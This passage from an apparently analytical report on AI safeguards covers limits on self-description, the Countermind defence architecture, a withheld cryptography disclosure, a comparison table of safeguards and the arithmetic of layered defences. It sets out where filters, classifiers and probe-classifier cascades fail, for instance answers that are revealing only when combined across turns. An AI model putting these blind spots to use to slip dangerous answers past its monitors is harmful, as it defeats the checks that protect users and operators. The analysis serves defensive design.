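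These proposals are untested, but the earlier examples suggest possible weaknesses. A budget for each turn doesn't limit the total, so at 1 bit per answer, six answers would be enough to identify one tool out of 64. The detector could also hinder honest users. A customer who asks "why can't you refund me?" is asking about a constraint, and could get a template instead of the real explanation they deserve.

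Pre-approved summaries look more promising. If everyone receives the same text, repeating the question reveals nothing new, and the operator can test the text against several simulated readers before publishing it. But the summary has to be accurate, and someone must update it whenever the system changes. None of the four remedies prevents a user from inferring a rule by watching the assistant's behavior.

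*Countermind* (Schwarz, 2025) also proposes a complete architecture. A gateway would check the structure and origin of every request before it reached the model. Another component would restrict which parts of the model's internal representation could influence an answer. A central component would keep a tamper-evident log and adjust the defences, and a separate area would examine images and audio. If the restriction on internal representations worked, the model could not draw on a forbidden subject even for a vague answer. But related subjects may share representations, so the restriction might also damage harmless answers.

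The Countermind paper includes a plan to measure successful attacks, wrongly blocked requests and delays, but no results. Schwarz later wrote that Countermind still needed empirical evaluation. Until someone builds and tests it, operators have no basis for treating it as a working safeguard.

### Announcing a discovery without its method

Developers also have to decide what to disclose about their models' discoveries. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government. They restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact timelines of the discoveries.

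The phrase about the internet is general, but the rest of the statement narrows it. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, because those rely on different mathematics. They also urge everyone to adopt the new standards sooner. A reader can infer that the weaknesses probably concern older methods that the new standards are meant to replace, so the wording is a fairly weak way to hide which cryptography is affected.

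The companies protected the most dangerous information, how to break the weak methods, by limiting who could see it rather than by using vague wording. An attacker who knows roughly which methods are weak still doesn't know how to break them, so the description could be specific enough to be useful. Organisations learned that they should replace older cryptography, and the two companies said they would move their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

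Anyone searching for such a weakness still learns from the announcement that one exists, which is valuable information. The companies acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States are also doing research, and that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Restricted access may therefore only allow more time for the switch. It also prevents most outside cryptographers from checking the findings or helping to judge how urgent the switch is.

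Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing the details carried little immediate risk.

A middle course between publishing sensitive evidence and withholding it is to let selected outsiders examine it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports how well models resist jailbreaks but withholds the prompts, templates and code. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers can inspect that material under controlled conditions.

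### How the safeguards compare

The strength of the evidence varies greatly, and the percentages come from different tests, so they don't rank the safeguards.

| Safeguard | What it sees | What it misses | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Each tool call and its result | Inferences from permitted data | Failures fell from 57.6% to 0.2% in simulated systems | Agents fulfilled fewer requests |
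| Minimum-necessary disclosure | Each value sent to a tool | Final answers, memory, combined outputs | Silent over-disclosure fell from 84% to 9% and from 76% to 6% | Questions about 20% of values |
| Training-data removal | Text before the model learns from it | Information in the prompt, skills learned from safe text | Mixed results on how easily further training restores the knowledge | Lost knowledge for everyone |
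| Whole-exchange classifier | One conversation | Other conversations, perhaps vague answers | One serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts | 0.05% refusals, about 1% more computation |
| Tracking across conversations | A user's history | Accounts that the operator can't link | No measured effect in the work discussed here | Stored records, false suspicion |
| Verified access | The user's identity | Later misuse of an answer | In use, but without published effect in the work discussed here | Delay, loss of anonymity, exclusion |
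| Limits on self-description | Questions and answers about safeguards | Inference from behaviour | Proposals only | Less explanation for users |

### When layers share a blind spot

An operator can combine several imperfect safeguards in a layered defence, in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Suppose three safeguards each miss 20% of dangerous answers. If their mistakes are independent, the share that all three miss is

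0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

Out of 1,000 dangerous answers, only eight would get through.

But suppose the safeguards are a keyword filter, a classifier that reads only the answer, and a simulated reader that also receives only the answer. All three would miss an answer that is revealing only in combination with an earlier one. If such answers make up 10% of the dangerous ones, each safeguard misses all of these and about 11.1% of the others, which gives the same 20% overall. If their other mistakes are independent, the share that all three miss is

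0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ ≈ 0.101, or about 10%.

About 101 dangerous answers now get through, although no individual safeguard has become worse. An operator who tested the three safeguards separately and multiplied the results would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 12.

Adding a fourth safeguard with the same blind spot would only reduce the number of dangerous answers that get through to about 100. Replacing one of the three with a safeguard that follows the whole conversation would help much more. If the replacement also misses 20% of dangerous answers, but independently of the other two, only about 22 would get through. Reframing instead changes the answer before any filter reads it.

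Cunningham and colleagues found an example of this benefit. The scores of their probe and an external classifier agreed less closely than those of two external classifiers, probably because the probe uses the model's internal activations instead of its text. Combining the probe with the better classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two external classifiers, and used less compute.

False alarms accumulate too. If each of three safeguards independently blocks 1% of harmless answers, together they block almost 3%. Cunningham and colleagues limited this problem by having the probe refer suspicious exchanges to the classifier instead of blocking them. The classifier would have allowed about 109 of every 110 exchanges that the probe referred. But the classifier never checks the exchanges that the probe lets pass. If a probe missed 5% of dangerous exchanges and the classifier missed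 20% of the rest, the pair would miss 24%, more than the classifier alone. The probe therefore has to be very sensitive, even if it refers many harmless exchanges.

Least privilege can limit the harm even after every other layer has failed. An attacker who reads 22 revealing answers still can't close another customer's account if the account-closing tool works only on the logged-in customer's own account.
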